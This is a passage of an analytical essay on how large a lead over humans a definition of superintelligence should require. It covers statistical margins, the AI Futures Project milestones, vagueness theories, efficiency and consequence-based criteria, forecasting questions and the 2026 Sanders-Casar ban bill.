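A defender can reply that these reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. But there is no accepted account of what a natural one would be, and Leike and Hutter describe a failed attempt to find one. Other critics object to giving simple environments more weight at all. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification.

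Genewein and colleagues use the score to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, though they say they don't mean the score literally. They acknowledge that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice. For anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad, they suggest restricting the sum to tasks of current and future human interest. Someone would then have to choose those tasks, a choice the score was supposed to avoid.

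### Statistical significance is not size

A definition meant to exclude the epsilon-smarter machine can still admit it if the required lead is measured in standard errors, which shrink as the test gets longer. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* has this problem because it requires a lead of two standard errors over expert ensembles. If the score differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, a lead of 0.2 points fails on 100 tasks and passes on 10,000, although the machine is no better.

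A machine that is one point ahead on every task would pass even a short test. Its lead never varies, so the standard deviation is zero and a lead of any size is infinitely many standard errors. If the standard deviation were 0.1 points instead, five tasks, the fewest the scale allows, would put the machine 22 standard errors ahead.

However, *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* sets five further conditions for superintelligence, and a machine with a tiny lead could fail any of them:

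- Its self-improvement must not be slowing down in at least 80% of the task families, or slowing sharply in the rest.
- It must score at least 0.9 out of 1 for coordinating several agents and for the accuracy of its stated probabilities, and, if it is a robot, for acting reliably and safely.
- It must score at least 0.9 for the amount of good work it does per dollar.
- It must keep adopting new tools and improving itself, with records that auditors can check.
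- Its overall index, which runs from 0 to 1, must be two "steps" above the level for AGI.

The condition on the overall index comes closest to requiring a large lead. In one version, each step divides the distance between the index and 1 by about 2.7. If the AGI level is 0.90, two steps take the index to 0.986. But the organisers choose the step size, and the scale sets no minimum. If each step closes only 1% of the remaining distance, an index of 0.902 meets the condition.

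The index may also fail to show a lead over humans. If organisers set full marks for an ability at the level of an expert team, a system that outperforms the team earns nothing extra. A high index would then show that a machine is close to expert teams across many abilities, but not how far ahead of them it is.

To test the size of a lead, organisers can subtract two standard errors from the average lead and check whether the result is at least the required margin. If the margin is 20 points and the standard deviation is 10, the machine needs an average lead of 22 points on 100 tasks, or 20.2 points on 10,000. A longer test then brings the required lead closer to 20 points instead of closer to zero.

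## Setting the size of the lead

The 20-point margin in these examples is arbitrary. A margin is large only relative to something else, and two proposals compare it with familiar gaps. Chalmers uses the gap between the most intelligent human and a mouse. The AI Futures Project uses twice the gap between the best humans and ordinary professionals.

### As far above people as people are above mice

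Chalmers defines AI++ as an AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This excludes a machine that scores one point higher than the best human, but the size of the required lead depends on how the distance is measured. Suppose a mouse scores 1 and the best human scores 100. If "as far beyond" means an equal difference, AI++ starts at 199, about twice the human score. If it means an equal ratio, AI++ starts at 10,000.

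No accepted test gives comparable scores to mice and people, so nobody can say which reading is right. On a written exam the mouse would get zero, so a machine would need twice the best human's score to lead that person by as much as the person leads the mouse. If the best human got 60 out of 100, no machine could pass, because it would need 120.

Chalmers's alternative, a fixed multiple such as 100 times human intelligence, also needs a scale. He says the multiple must be large enough on that scale that people would reasonably count the result as superintelligence. He also concedes that if his argument for an intelligence explosion works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaling of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. The mouse comparison shows what kind of system he has in mind, but a judge couldn't use it to decide a close case.

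### Milestones with and without a margin

The AI Futures Project uses four milestones for AI that matches or surpasses the best humans. Two concern only AI research, and two cover virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Milestone | Human standard | Minimum lead |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The top researcher at the company developing the AI | None |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | The same | Twice the gap between the company's top and median researchers |
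| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | None |
| ASI | The best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional |

Despite their names, SAR and TED-AI require no lead, so a machine that only equals the best humans can qualify. The one-point machine would probably be a TED-AI but not an ASI.

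Each milestone also has a practical version. A TED-AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It must be able to do any tenth of these jobs at once with half of the country's AI computing power, but it doesn't have to do all of them at once. An ASI must be able to automate the same share of jobs with the required lead over the best humans.

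In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues described the first milestone, an SAR, as roughly the point at which a company would choose AIs alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. How much more AI must then improve to become an SIAR depends on the margin.

### Twice the gap, step by step

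In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland describes superintelligence as "much better than the best humans at every cognitive task". The rule from the AI Futures Project puts a number on "much". For an SIAR, it works as follows:

1. Imagine an unlimited population produced by the same process as the company's researchers, for example by sampling from "parallel Earths".
2. Find the AI's percentile in this population, meaning the share of people it outperforms.
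3. Use a bell curve to convert the percentile into a number of standard deviations above the median, s. An AI ahead of 84% of people is at 1, and one ahead of 97.7% is at 2.
4. The AI becomes an SIAR when s(AI) − s(top) = 2 × (s(top) − s(median)).

The median is at zero, so the line is at three times s(top).

An imaginary population of enough Earths will usually include someone better than the machine, which keeps the machine's percentile below 100. The rule uses only the order of the raw scores, so squaring them or taking their logarithms doesn't change the result.

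The line's position depends on how many researchers the company has. The table uses Balakrishnan and colleagues' formula for the expected ability of a group's best member, on the assumption that ability follows a bell curve.

| Researchers | Top researcher, in standard deviations | SIAR line | People as good as an SIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 4.6 | One in about 500,000 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 7.5 | One in about 35 trillion |
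| 1,000 | 3.2 | 9.7 | One in about 10²² |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 11.6 | One in about 3 × 10³⁰ |

With 1,000 researchers on each Earth, finding one person at the SIAR line would take about 10¹⁹ Earths. A very talented human could reach the line if there were only ten researchers, so the rule can admit a trivial case when the group is small.

The line also depends on luck, because the top researcher's position in a group of 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 0.35, and the rule triples any difference. If the best researcher happens to be 0.35 above the expected level, the line rises from 9.7 to 10.8, where people are about 50,000 times rarer than at 9.7.

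The factor of two is a choice, but a reason to prefer it to a factor of one is that it puts the line well beyond anyone we could expect to find. With 1,000 researchers, a factor of one would put the line at 6.5 standard deviations, or one person in about 22 billion. That is close to the level we would expect of the best person among the eight billion alive if they all had the same distribution of ability as the researchers.

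### What the lead would mean in research

A lead of 6.5 standard deviations over the top researcher is hard to picture. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give an earlier version of the rule that is more concrete because it measures the value of a researcher's work. They asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times faster, or 3.25 times if only research taste improved.

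Kokotajlo and Lifland double the gap on a logarithmic scale, which means squaring the ratio. An SIAR's research taste is therefore 3.25², or about 10.6, times as good as the best human's. If the median researcher scores 1 and the best scores 3.25, doubling the raw gap instead would give the SIAR 7.75, only 2.4 times the best researcher's score. They chose a logarithmic scale because it fits the distribution of researchers' abilities better. If the logarithm of ability follows a bell curve, the version with standard deviations also gives 10.6.

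Even so, their wording is ambiguous. In one place they write that the AI is "2 doublings" further above the top researcher than the top researcher is above the median. Taken literally, that would make the AI 3.25 × 4 = 13 times as good as the best human.

The required lead also depends on the estimate of the human gap. Lifland and colleagues reported in August 2026 that Lifland had raised his estimate of the research-taste ratio from 3.7 to 4 because of a forthcoming evaluation. A comment on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* suggests that an AI company's best employee is probably ten times better than its median employee at using computing power.

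| Best researcher compared with the median | SIAR compared with the best researcher |
|---|---|
| 3.25 times as good | 10.6 times as good |
| 3.7 times | 13.7 times |
| 4 times | 16 times |
| 6.25 times | 39 times |
| 10 times | 100 times |

Lifland's revision raised the threshold by 17% without any change in what AI could do. The rows don't all measure the same ability, so a definition has to specify which ability it refers to.

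### Which median?

The lead an SIAR needs depends on whom the company hires. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a leading AI company has at least three times, and possibly ten times, the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. If the company's best researcher is 3.25 times as good as its median, that researcher is about 10 to 33 times as good as the worldwide median. If the gap were measured from the worldwide median, a lead of twice the gap would require a machine roughly 100 to 1,000 times as good as the best human, instead of 10.6 times.

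In its definition of ASI, the AI Futures Project tries to remove such differences between professions. It defines "the median professional" as the person who would be in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, an American university admissions test, had professional training in the task. Otherwise, the machine's required lead would vary for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the work. A large profession would tend to have a better top performer than a small one, and a profession with strict entry standards would have a better median than one anyone can join.

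This makes the rule fairer but harder to apply. Most SAT takers never train as surgeons, translators or tax lawyers, so someone would have to estimate how good the median person would become at each job. That is difficult because the people who enter a profession are often those with the most aptitude for it.

### No data reach the line

Step 2 of the rule is to look up the machine's percentile, but no table of human results extends to one person in 10²². The best of eight billion people would be about 6.4 standard deviations above the median, so any percentile beyond that comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

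Suppose the median researcher scores 100 on some test and the best of 1,000 scores 132. If the scores follow a bell curve, the SIAR line is at 196. If their logarithms follow a bell curve, it is at 230. Between the median and the best researcher, the scores expected under these two assumptions never differ by much more than one point, but at the SIAR line they differ by 34. A machine that scores 210 would be an SIAR under the first assumption but 20 points short under the second.

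Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that research taste has a long upper tail and shows no sign of approaching a limit among humans. They suggest that with 1,000 or a million Earths there might be someone about ten times better than today's best researcher, roughly the level of an SIAR, though they call this highly speculative. The curve they assume for a company's researchers gives much smaller numbers. With 1,000 researchers per Earth and a ratio of 3.25 between the best and the median, the best person on 1,000 Earths would be 1.8 times as good as the best on one, and the best on a million Earths would be 2.8 times as good. A tenfold difference would require a heavier tail or a more varied population, which is possible because they are discussing all of humanity and not one company's staff.

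### When experts are tightly bunched

A margin based on differences between humans becomes very small when humans barely differ. Suppose 1,000 specialists classify medical scans with a median accuracy of 98.0% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. As *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains, we can convert the standard result to any bell curve by multiplying by its standard deviation and adding its mean:

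- Best specialist: 98.0 + 3.24 × 0.1 = 98.32%
- Line for a superintelligent scan reader: 98.0 + 9.73 × 0.1 = 98.97%

A machine with 99.0% accuracy passes, although the line is only 0.65 percentage points above the best specialist. In 10,000 scans, the best specialist makes about 168 mistakes and a machine at the line makes about 103. The rule therefore still admits machines with a trivial lead in raw accuracy. It places the 99.0% machine as far above the specialists as an SIAR is above AI researchers, but few people would call that machine superintelligent.

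An absolute limit on human ability would make this worse. If no possible human could react to a signal in less than 100 milliseconds, a machine that took 99 would outperform everyone on every parallel Earth. Its percentile would be 100 and its lead in standard deviations would be infinite, even if the best researcher in the company took 101 milliseconds.

A rule based on raw scores has the opposite problem. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, discuss RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which the median human scored 0.66 in eight hours. They estimate the best human's level at about 1.5 and the highest possible score at about 1.67. If a machine had to beat the best human by twice the gap between the best and median humans, it would need to score 3.18, which is above that maximum. Measuring the lead in standard deviations would not remove the ceiling.

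The best defence of the AI Futures rule is that a small raw gain can be a large achievement when human scores are close together. If 1,000 trained people all score within a few tenths of a point of one another, perhaps further progress is extremely hard, and a machine that scores well above them may have an ability that none of them has.

Whether this defence works depends on why the specialists' accuracies are so close together. Suppose their remaining mistakes are slips, and a colleague checks the best specialist's work. The colleague needs to catch only two in five mistakes, without adding any, to raise accuracy above 98.97%. The machine is then no better than two careful people, so its lead is trivial as a measure of intelligence, though it would still be useful to a hospital.

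Now suppose the specialists all miss the same scans because no human can see the disease in them. Neither a colleague's check nor extra time would help. A machine that correctly reads 65 of these scans in every 10,000 can do something that people can't, so the defence succeeds. Organisers could find out which case they have by letting specialists check one another's work and take longer over it, but not by looking at the spread in the specialists' scores.

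The observed spread may reflect chance more than ability. If each specialist reads only 1,000 scans, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.44 points, more than four times the real difference between them. Using the observed spread would then put the line at about 102%, which no machine can reach. With 10,000 scans each, the line would be near 99.7%. The organisers have to remove the effect of chance before applying the rule, or the definition will depend on how many scans each specialist reads.

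Bunching weakens the definition of a superintelligent scan reader more than the definition of an ASI. An ASI needs the same lead on virtually all cognitive tasks, including many on which people differ widely, so it can't qualify through a few tasks where that lead is easy to reach. A definition for one profession doesn't include those other tasks. Its writer could add a condition in raw terms, such as making at most a tenth as many mistakes as the best specialist. That would raise the threshold to 99.83%, but the writer would then have to explain why a tenth is the right fraction.

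### Reasons for choosing a size

We can set the size of the lead by looking at the decision that depends on the definition. Suppose a hospital has a second specialist check every scan and wants to know when a machine could replace both people. If the best specialist is 98.32% accurate and the second catches half of the first one's mistakes, together they are 99.16% accurate. The machine needs to beat that, which means leading the best specialist alone by more than 0.84 points. This is not much more than the 0.65 points from the AI Futures rule, but the hospital can explain it by pointing to the accuracy of the two people the machine would replace.

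A general definition of superintelligence isn't written for any one decision, so its writer may have to set the lead by a gap between humans. The writer should choose a gap whose effects people have measured, such as how much more an expert team achieves than a team of ordinary professionals with the same time and equipment. Eight friends' guesses about research speed are weak evidence for the size of a gap. The writer should also state the lead in raw terms, so that readers can see when twice the gap means 65 fewer mistakes in 10,000.

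A margin can be justified without a ratio if the system can do things that humans never could. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and never play as well as the best programs. They expect AI eventually to make discoveries that human civilisation never could, just as humans have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could. They admit that they don't know how to express such cases as multiples of human speed, because the multiple would be infinite.

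A definition could use this idea by requiring a lead that people can't close with more time. Nobody can verify that experts would never catch up, but organisers can give them ten times as long as the machine, and then a hundred times. If the experts catch up, the machine's lead was mostly in speed. If their results stop improving well below the machine's, it can do something they can't, though the organisers still have to decide how large a gap is enough.

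## Handling cases just below the line, and defining without a line

However large the required margin, some machine will fall just short of it. With a margin of 20 points, a machine 19.9 points ahead of the best human doesn't qualify, though no user could tell it apart from one that does.

### The argument by small steps

This complaint is a form of the sorites argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains that the name comes from the Greek word for a heap, and that historians usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. For superintelligence it runs:

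1. A machine 1,000 points ahead of the best human is superintelligent.
2. If a machine is superintelligent, so is one whose lead is 0.1 points smaller.
3. So, after 10,000 steps, a machine level with the best human is superintelligent.

The argument works equally well in reverse. If a machine level with the best human isn't superintelligent, and an extra 0.1 points never makes the difference, then a machine 1,000 points ahead isn't superintelligent either.

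The argument requires a series in which each case barely differs from the next, and a word that clearly applies at one end and clearly doesn't at the other. AI development could supply such a series even without an agreed scale, because a developer could save thousands of copies of a model during training, each very slightly better than the one before.

The second premise is false under a bare comparison, because a machine that leads humans by 0.1 points only ties with them after losing 0.1 points. It is also false for a stated margin of 20 points. The argument therefore applies only to definitions that use words like "far" and "much", words Good and Bostrom needed to exclude the one-point machine. Someone who replaces these words with a number avoids the paradox, but still has to explain why the number isn't slightly lower.

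The lack of a definite line between the one-point machine and the 1,000-point machine doesn't show that they are the same. LibreTexts' *Drawing the Line* calls this mistaken inference the line-drawing fallacy.

### Three theories of the missing line

*Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) lists the epistemic theory, supervaluationism and the degree theory of truth among the most popular accounts of vague words. To see what they imply, suppose everyone agrees that a lead below 10 points is too small for superintelligence and a lead of 100 points is enough.

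On the epistemic theory, "superintelligent" has an exact boundary that nobody can find, perhaps at 43.7 points. People's use of the word fixes the boundary, but nobody can know all the facts about that use or how they combine. A machine 50 points ahead either is superintelligent or isn't, and no test would reveal which. People can still know the clear cases. If their sense of the word is accurate to within 15 points, they can know that a machine 60 points ahead qualifies, but they would be right about the 50-point machine only by luck.

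This theory keeps ordinary logic, in which every statement is true or false. Even its supporters admit that it is hard to believe, and a boundary that nobody can locate does not help anyone settle a bet.

Supervaluationism counts a statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line. The acceptable lines here run from 10 to 100 points, so a machine 150 points ahead is superintelligent and the one-point machine is not. The claim that the 50-point machine is superintelligent is neither true nor false. Supervaluationism is the most useful of the three theories for someone writing a definition, because people can agree to exclude the one-point machine without agreeing on a margin.

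The theory has the odd consequence that some exact lead is the minimum for superintelligence, because that is true wherever we draw the line, yet it isn't true of any particular lead. The range of acceptable lines also has edges. If 10 points is an acceptable margin, it is hard to see why 9.9 isn't, and the argument by small steps starts again.

Degree theories allow a statement to be partly true. If truth rises evenly from 0 at 10 points to 1 at 100, the claim that the 50-point machine is superintelligent is 0.44 true. In a standard version of the theory, each 0.1-point step of the second premise is then about 0.999 true, which explains why the premise is so convincing. But the small losses add up, and after 900 steps the degree of truth has fallen to 0.

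Critics ask what justifies any particular number. They also point out that we can't always say which of two patches is redder, since one may differ in hue and the other in brightness. Similarly, if one machine is better at mathematics and another at medicine, there may be no answer to which is closer to superintelligence.

A machine whose lead varies between 19 and 21 points from one test to the next is a borderline case of another kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness distinguishes absolute borderline cases from those that are unknowable only by a given method. A longer test can show whether the machine's average lead is above 20 points, but no test can show whether a lead of exactly 50 points counts as "far" ahead.

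### Why "smarter" and "super" come apart

The grammar of comparison helps explain why the bare definition sounds reasonable but gives strange results. In *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, the linguist Kennedy explains that if Kim is 90 centimetres tall and Lee is 89.5, "Kim is taller than Lee" is true but "Kim is tall compared to Lee" sounds wrong. His earlier slides, *Vagueness and Comparison* (Kennedy, 2008), make the same point with planets. Uranus is bigger than Neptune, and it is big compared to Earth, but it would be odd to say that it is big compared to Neptune.

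Castillo-Gamboa, Wellwood and Rudin tested this contrast in *Being tall compared to compared to being tall and being taller*. They showed 40 people sets of 12 lines and asked some whether the blue line was "taller than" the red one, and others whether it was "tall compared to" the red one. For "taller than", 91% of answers matched the true order whether the lines were one, three or five places apart. For "tall compared to", the figure rose from 90% for neighbouring lines to 94% for lines five places apart.

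The effect is small, and people accepted "tall compared to" even for most neighbouring lines. But it fits the theory that any difference is enough for "taller than", while "tall compared to" requires a difference above a threshold that depends on the context. In the notation used for superintelligence, "taller than" requires H + ε and "tall compared to" requires H + m, where m is that threshold.

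"Smarter than any human" clearly works like "taller than", while "superintelligent" seems to work more like "tall compared to", although these linguists don't discuss that word. If so, people can consistently say that the one-point machine is smarter than any human but not superintelligent, even though the bare definition treats the two descriptions as equivalent.

Other adjectives apply to any amount of a property. A wire that is more bent than another is bent, even if only slightly. Kennedy notes that "slightly" goes naturally with such words, as in "slightly bent", but not with words like "long". "Slightly superhuman" sounds fine to many people, but "slightly superintelligent" sounds odd. A writer who defines superintelligence as superhuman performance may lose the margin this way.

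Differences too small to count can also add up. Van Rooij's *Implicit versus explicit comparatives* treats "tall compared to" as a semi-order, a kind of ranking in which small differences don't count. Suppose a lead must reach 20 points to count, and each new AI model is 15 points ahead of the last. No model's lead over its predecessor counts, but the second new model is 30 points ahead of the original. People who compare each release only with the previous one could miss the point at which AI became far smarter than humans.

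Kennedy warns that the contrast is less clear for words such as "clever", which combine several abilities. He describes Grinsell's work, which applies a theorem about voting to argue that comparisons using such words can run in a circle. Ana, Ben and Chen, the invented people who each took three tests, are an example. If winning two tests out of three makes someone smarter, then Ben is smarter than Ana, Ana is smarter than Chen, and Chen is smarter than Ben, so there is no smartest person for a machine to beat. The one-point machine avoids this because it wins every test.

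### Arbitrary lines and trivial lines

The law often draws arbitrary lines. In *The Law of Emerging Adults*, Ryan describes the age of majority as a bright line between two very different legal regimes, one of dependency and parental control and the other of autonomy and responsibility. Nobody matures overnight on their eighteenth birthday, and a line a few months earlier would probably work about as well. But the line puts most people on the side where they belong, and officials can check a date of birth.

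Now suppose a country set the age of majority at three. Officials could check that age just as easily, but it would let small children sign contracts. The line would fail its purpose, and moving it by a few months wouldn't help.

A 20-point margin for superintelligence is arbitrary in the way that an age of majority of 18 is. A margin of zero is much less arbitrary, because it marks the point where the machine overtakes people. Kennedy reports a theory that when a scale has an end, people settle on it as the threshold because it is easy to agree on. That may also explain the appeal of defining superintelligence as "smarter than humans" with no margin. But a margin of zero is far too low for identifying machines that nobody could resist.

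Whether a line is trivial thus depends on its purpose. In *Line Drawing in the Dark*, Kolber (2021) imagines a hundred women lined up by height and someone who has to mark where the "tall" ones begin. The task makes no sense until that person knows whether "tall" means tall enough to reach a certain shelf or to play professional basketball. He argues that jurors face the same problem when they must decide whether a reckless killing was manslaughter or murder without knowing the sentence for either.

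Experts judging whether a machine is superintelligent should therefore know what will follow from their answer. But Kolber considers the risk that jurors who know the sentence may refuse to convict because they think it too harsh. Experts might be equally reluctant to answer "yes" if they knew it would shut down a popular product.

Kolber also suggests making the law "smoother", so that a small change in the facts changes the outcome only slightly. Suppose a developer must buy $100 million of insurance if its machine is at least 20 points ahead of the best human, and none otherwise. Near the line, an error of 0.2 points could change the required insurance by $100 million. If the developer instead had to buy $5 million of insurance for each point, the same error would change it by $1 million. The one-point machine would need $5 million of insurance, and nobody would have to decide whether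 it was superintelligent.

Some decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether a bet pays out, but the rules can still specify what to do when a machine's lead is uncertain. Suppose the line is 20 points, the machine's measured lead is 18, and the standard error is 2. The chance that its true lead is at least 20 is roughly 16%. If missing a superintelligent machine would be nine times as bad as wrongly including another one, it makes sense to include any machine with more than a 10% chance of qualifying, so this one counts.

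### Efficiency relative to humans

Yudkowsky has proposed a test of advanced AI that needs no margin. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on a website that published his work on AI alignment, defines two properties:

- A system is epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't predict the direction of its errors. Even a superintelligence couldn't know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but you shouldn't be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high.
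- It is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its plans always serve its own goals at least as well as the best plan you can think of.

According to the entry, a system that is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain is almost surely superintelligent. Share prices are the closest everyday comparison. Someone who claims to know that a heavily traded share will rise 10% next month is probably wrong, because other traders would already have used that information. But companies are not efficient. A company's share price often rises when it fires its chief executive, because outsiders had already seen the mistake.

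An epsilon-smarter system could easily fail this test. Suppose a machine overestimates the time needed for every building project by 5%, while the best engineer's estimates are off by 8% in directions nobody can predict. The machine is more accurate, but anyone who has noticed its bias can correct its estimates. The machine is therefore not epistemically efficient, even if it outscores every human on every test.

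A system can also pass without being ahead of humanity as a whole, because its plans only have to be at least as good as the best human plan, but it still wouldn't be a trivial case. Suppose the best planner alive finds the best human plan for 700 of 1,000 problems, and other people find it for the other 300. An efficient system must at least match the best human plan on all 1,000, so it beats the best planner on 300 even if it never improves on what somebody could have thought of. Efficiency excludes trivial cases in the same way as a strong comparison class.

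The argument that a tiny lead in a single ability would be enough for epistemic efficiency works only if the machine catches every error in its work that any person would catch. The argument is that if a machine is better than everyone at predicting its own errors, and corrects those it predicts, people should have no predictable errors left to find. But a machine that catches 91% of its errors, when the best person catches 90%, may still leave some that this person would have noticed.

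The test is also too strict for many purposes. A system that revolutionised medicine but always overestimated rainfall by 10% would fail it. Correcting the rainfall estimates wouldn't change the system's economic value or danger much.

Efficiency is hard to test because nobody can show that no person will ever find a predictable error. Organisers could publish 1,000 of the machine's estimates and offer a prize for predicting which were too high and which too low. If only a few people enter, someone who is right 55% of the time has probably found a bias. If a million people enter and all of them guess at random, the luckiest will be right about 58% of the time, so the organisers would have to test the winners again on new estimates.

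They would also have to decide which tools people may use. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* gives the example that people can no longer detect systematic mistakes in a chess engine's moves without help from a machine. People might be able to detect such mistakes with the help of a stronger engine.

Plans are harder to test than estimates. In chess, people can return to an earlier position and try the move they prefer, but nobody can replay a company's last ten years with a different strategy. The organisers must also know the system's goals, since a plan that looks foolish may serve a goal they haven't thought of. They can avoid that problem by setting the goal themselves, as long as the system really pursues it.

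### Defining superintelligence by its consequences

Another approach avoids comparing the machine's ability with a human's. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes thresholds that don't depend on where humans are on the scale. A definition based on consequences might count a system as superintelligent if it could disempower humanity, as a clause in the Sanders-Casar bill in the US Congress does. This ties the threshold to something people care about, and a slightly better test score no longer qualifies a machine by itself.

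But the definition would let in other unintended cases. A narrow program that could design an unstoppable disease might be able to disempower humanity even if it couldn't hold a conversation. To exclude such a program, the definition would also have to require general ability.

Whether a system qualifies would also depend on the world's defences. A machine could stop being superintelligent without changing at all, because governments had improved their computer security. If two rival machines were each far smarter than humanity but could stop each other, neither could take over alone, so neither would qualify.

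A definition that uses the words "could disempower" also needs a probability threshold, because almost any capable system might have some tiny chance of success. If the threshold is 50%, a system with a 49.9% chance is just below the line.

Nobody can safely run the experiment, because a positive result would be the disaster. A negative result would be weak evidence, because the system might have had the ability and not used it. Researchers can test parts of the ability in isolation, such as breaking into a closed computer network, but they would have to guess how the parts combine. Less dangerous consequences are easier to check. For example, a company can find out whether a system can run its accounts department by letting it try under supervision.

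### A score instead of a line

The remaining option is to report how far ahead of humans a system is without deciding whether it is superintelligent. The one-point machine is then no longer a problem, because it is just reported as scoring one point above the best human.

Genewein and colleagues set no precise threshold because they treat intelligence as a continuum and need only a significant distance between AGI and ASI. They also suggest that AI may transform society in a series of changes rather than a single step, in which case a single threshold would be a poor guide to when they will happen.

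A continuous measure doesn't guarantee gradual progress, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge. A single release could raise the lead from 5 points to 60, and then nobody would have to classify a machine at 19.9. Cases just below the line are most troublesome when progress is slow.

Graded levels, such as those of Morris and colleagues, are a compromise. They give readers more information than a single line, but each boundary between levels has its own cases just below it. Adding lower levels also doesn't fix a top level that is defined by a bare comparison.

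With a score, users have to choose the level at which they act. A hospital might let a system work alone once it is 1 point ahead of its specialists, while a government might require special security at 40 points. This is often an advantage, because users know the consequences of their own decisions better than the scale's designer does. But someone who reads that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 still needs to know which score the forecaster has in mind.

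## Writing the definition into a forecasting question or a law

Someone who settles a bet or enforces a criminal law needs a yes or no answer, so reporting how far ahead of people a system is isn't enough. Whoever writes the question or law has to fix details that a philosopher can leave open, and a careless choice may cost somebody money or send them to prison.

### A forecasting question with no margin

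In the Metaculus forecasting question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asks how soon superintelligence will follow a first, limited form of AGI. To count as superintelligent, an AI must be able to do any task that humans could do in 2021 "as well or superior to the best humans", or learn it within seven days.

The words "as well" allow a tie, so a machine doesn't need the one-point lead. A set of software copies of all the record holders would qualify without running 1% faster than the originals. But as the example of Ana, Ben and Chen showed, a machine that ties with the best person at everything is far ahead of any one person. Calculators and other narrow systems don't qualify, because the question covers every task. That requirement therefore excludes most of the trivial cases that a required margin would exclude.

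The greater risk is that the question resolves too late. "Any task" includes playing tennis and repairing a roof, so an AI that had transformed medicine and physics would still fail if it lacked a good enough body. Read literally, the phrase even includes donating a kidney. The seven-day allowance can also make testing slow. Giving one system a week to learn each of 1,000 tasks in turn would take 19 years, though letting copies learn in parallel would cut this to a week.

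### How much the wording moves the date

In late October 2025, the estimate from 332 forecasters was 32.6 months between the first weakly general AI and full superintelligence. The estimate on a related Metaculus question, about a superintelligent "oracle" that only answers questions, was 22.4 months. Forecasters on a third question expected the first weakly general AI in September 2027, which would put the oracle in about August 2029 and full superintelligence in about June 2030. Medians don't strictly add up this way, and different people answered each question, but a ten-month gap is plausible if physical tasks take longer.

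The AI Futures Project separates AI that equals top experts from ASI, which must also meet the twice-the-gap rule. In December 2025, Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that ASI would arrive within a year of AI that could fully automate coding, and a 60% chance that it would arrive within three years. Expert-level AI should arrive between those two milestones, so his figures imply at least a 30% chance that it would come within a year of ASI. In that case, requiring the margin would hardly affect the date. The margin could matter much more if progress took longer, and he gave a 40% chance that going from automated coding to ASI would take over three years. These figures predate the faster progress of 2026.

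Wording can have a much bigger effect than that. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics' median date for AGI was 2047 if it meant machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 if it meant machines that could do so in every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second milestone shouldn't come decades after the first. The 69-year gap suggests the respondents were reacting to the wording, so a forecaster who cites either date without its definition tells readers very little.

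### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent US ban on superintelligence. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers AI that can "match or exceed" people's cognitive abilities on "a broad range" of tasks, and AI that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who break the law could spend up to 20 years in prison.

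The first part only requires a system to match humans, and it doesn't specify which humans or how many tasks make a broad range. A system that matched the median adult on 50 varied tasks could qualify, although most researchers would call it an AGI at best.

Other descriptions of the bill set different thresholds. A press release issued the same day by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence", which excludes systems that only match it. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders himself spoke of AI smarter than any human, a much higher standard than the median adult. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the text that the two lawmakers introduced on 23 September as covering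 systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) similarly refers to systems that exceed human cognitive ability. If these accounts are exact, a system that only matches humans is no longer covered, but one that exceeds them by any margin still is.

The definition doesn't say which humans to compare models with, and whether models already on sale qualify depends mainly on that choice. If "human" means the median adult, they almost certainly match human performance across a broad range of tasks. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are one example. If "human" means the best person at each task, a model would have to match champions and leading scientists across the whole range, and a court could reasonably find that none does.

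OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought Astra could qualify as AGI. If he was right, Astra already met the first part of the definition in the lawmakers' summary when they published it.

#### The list of warning signs

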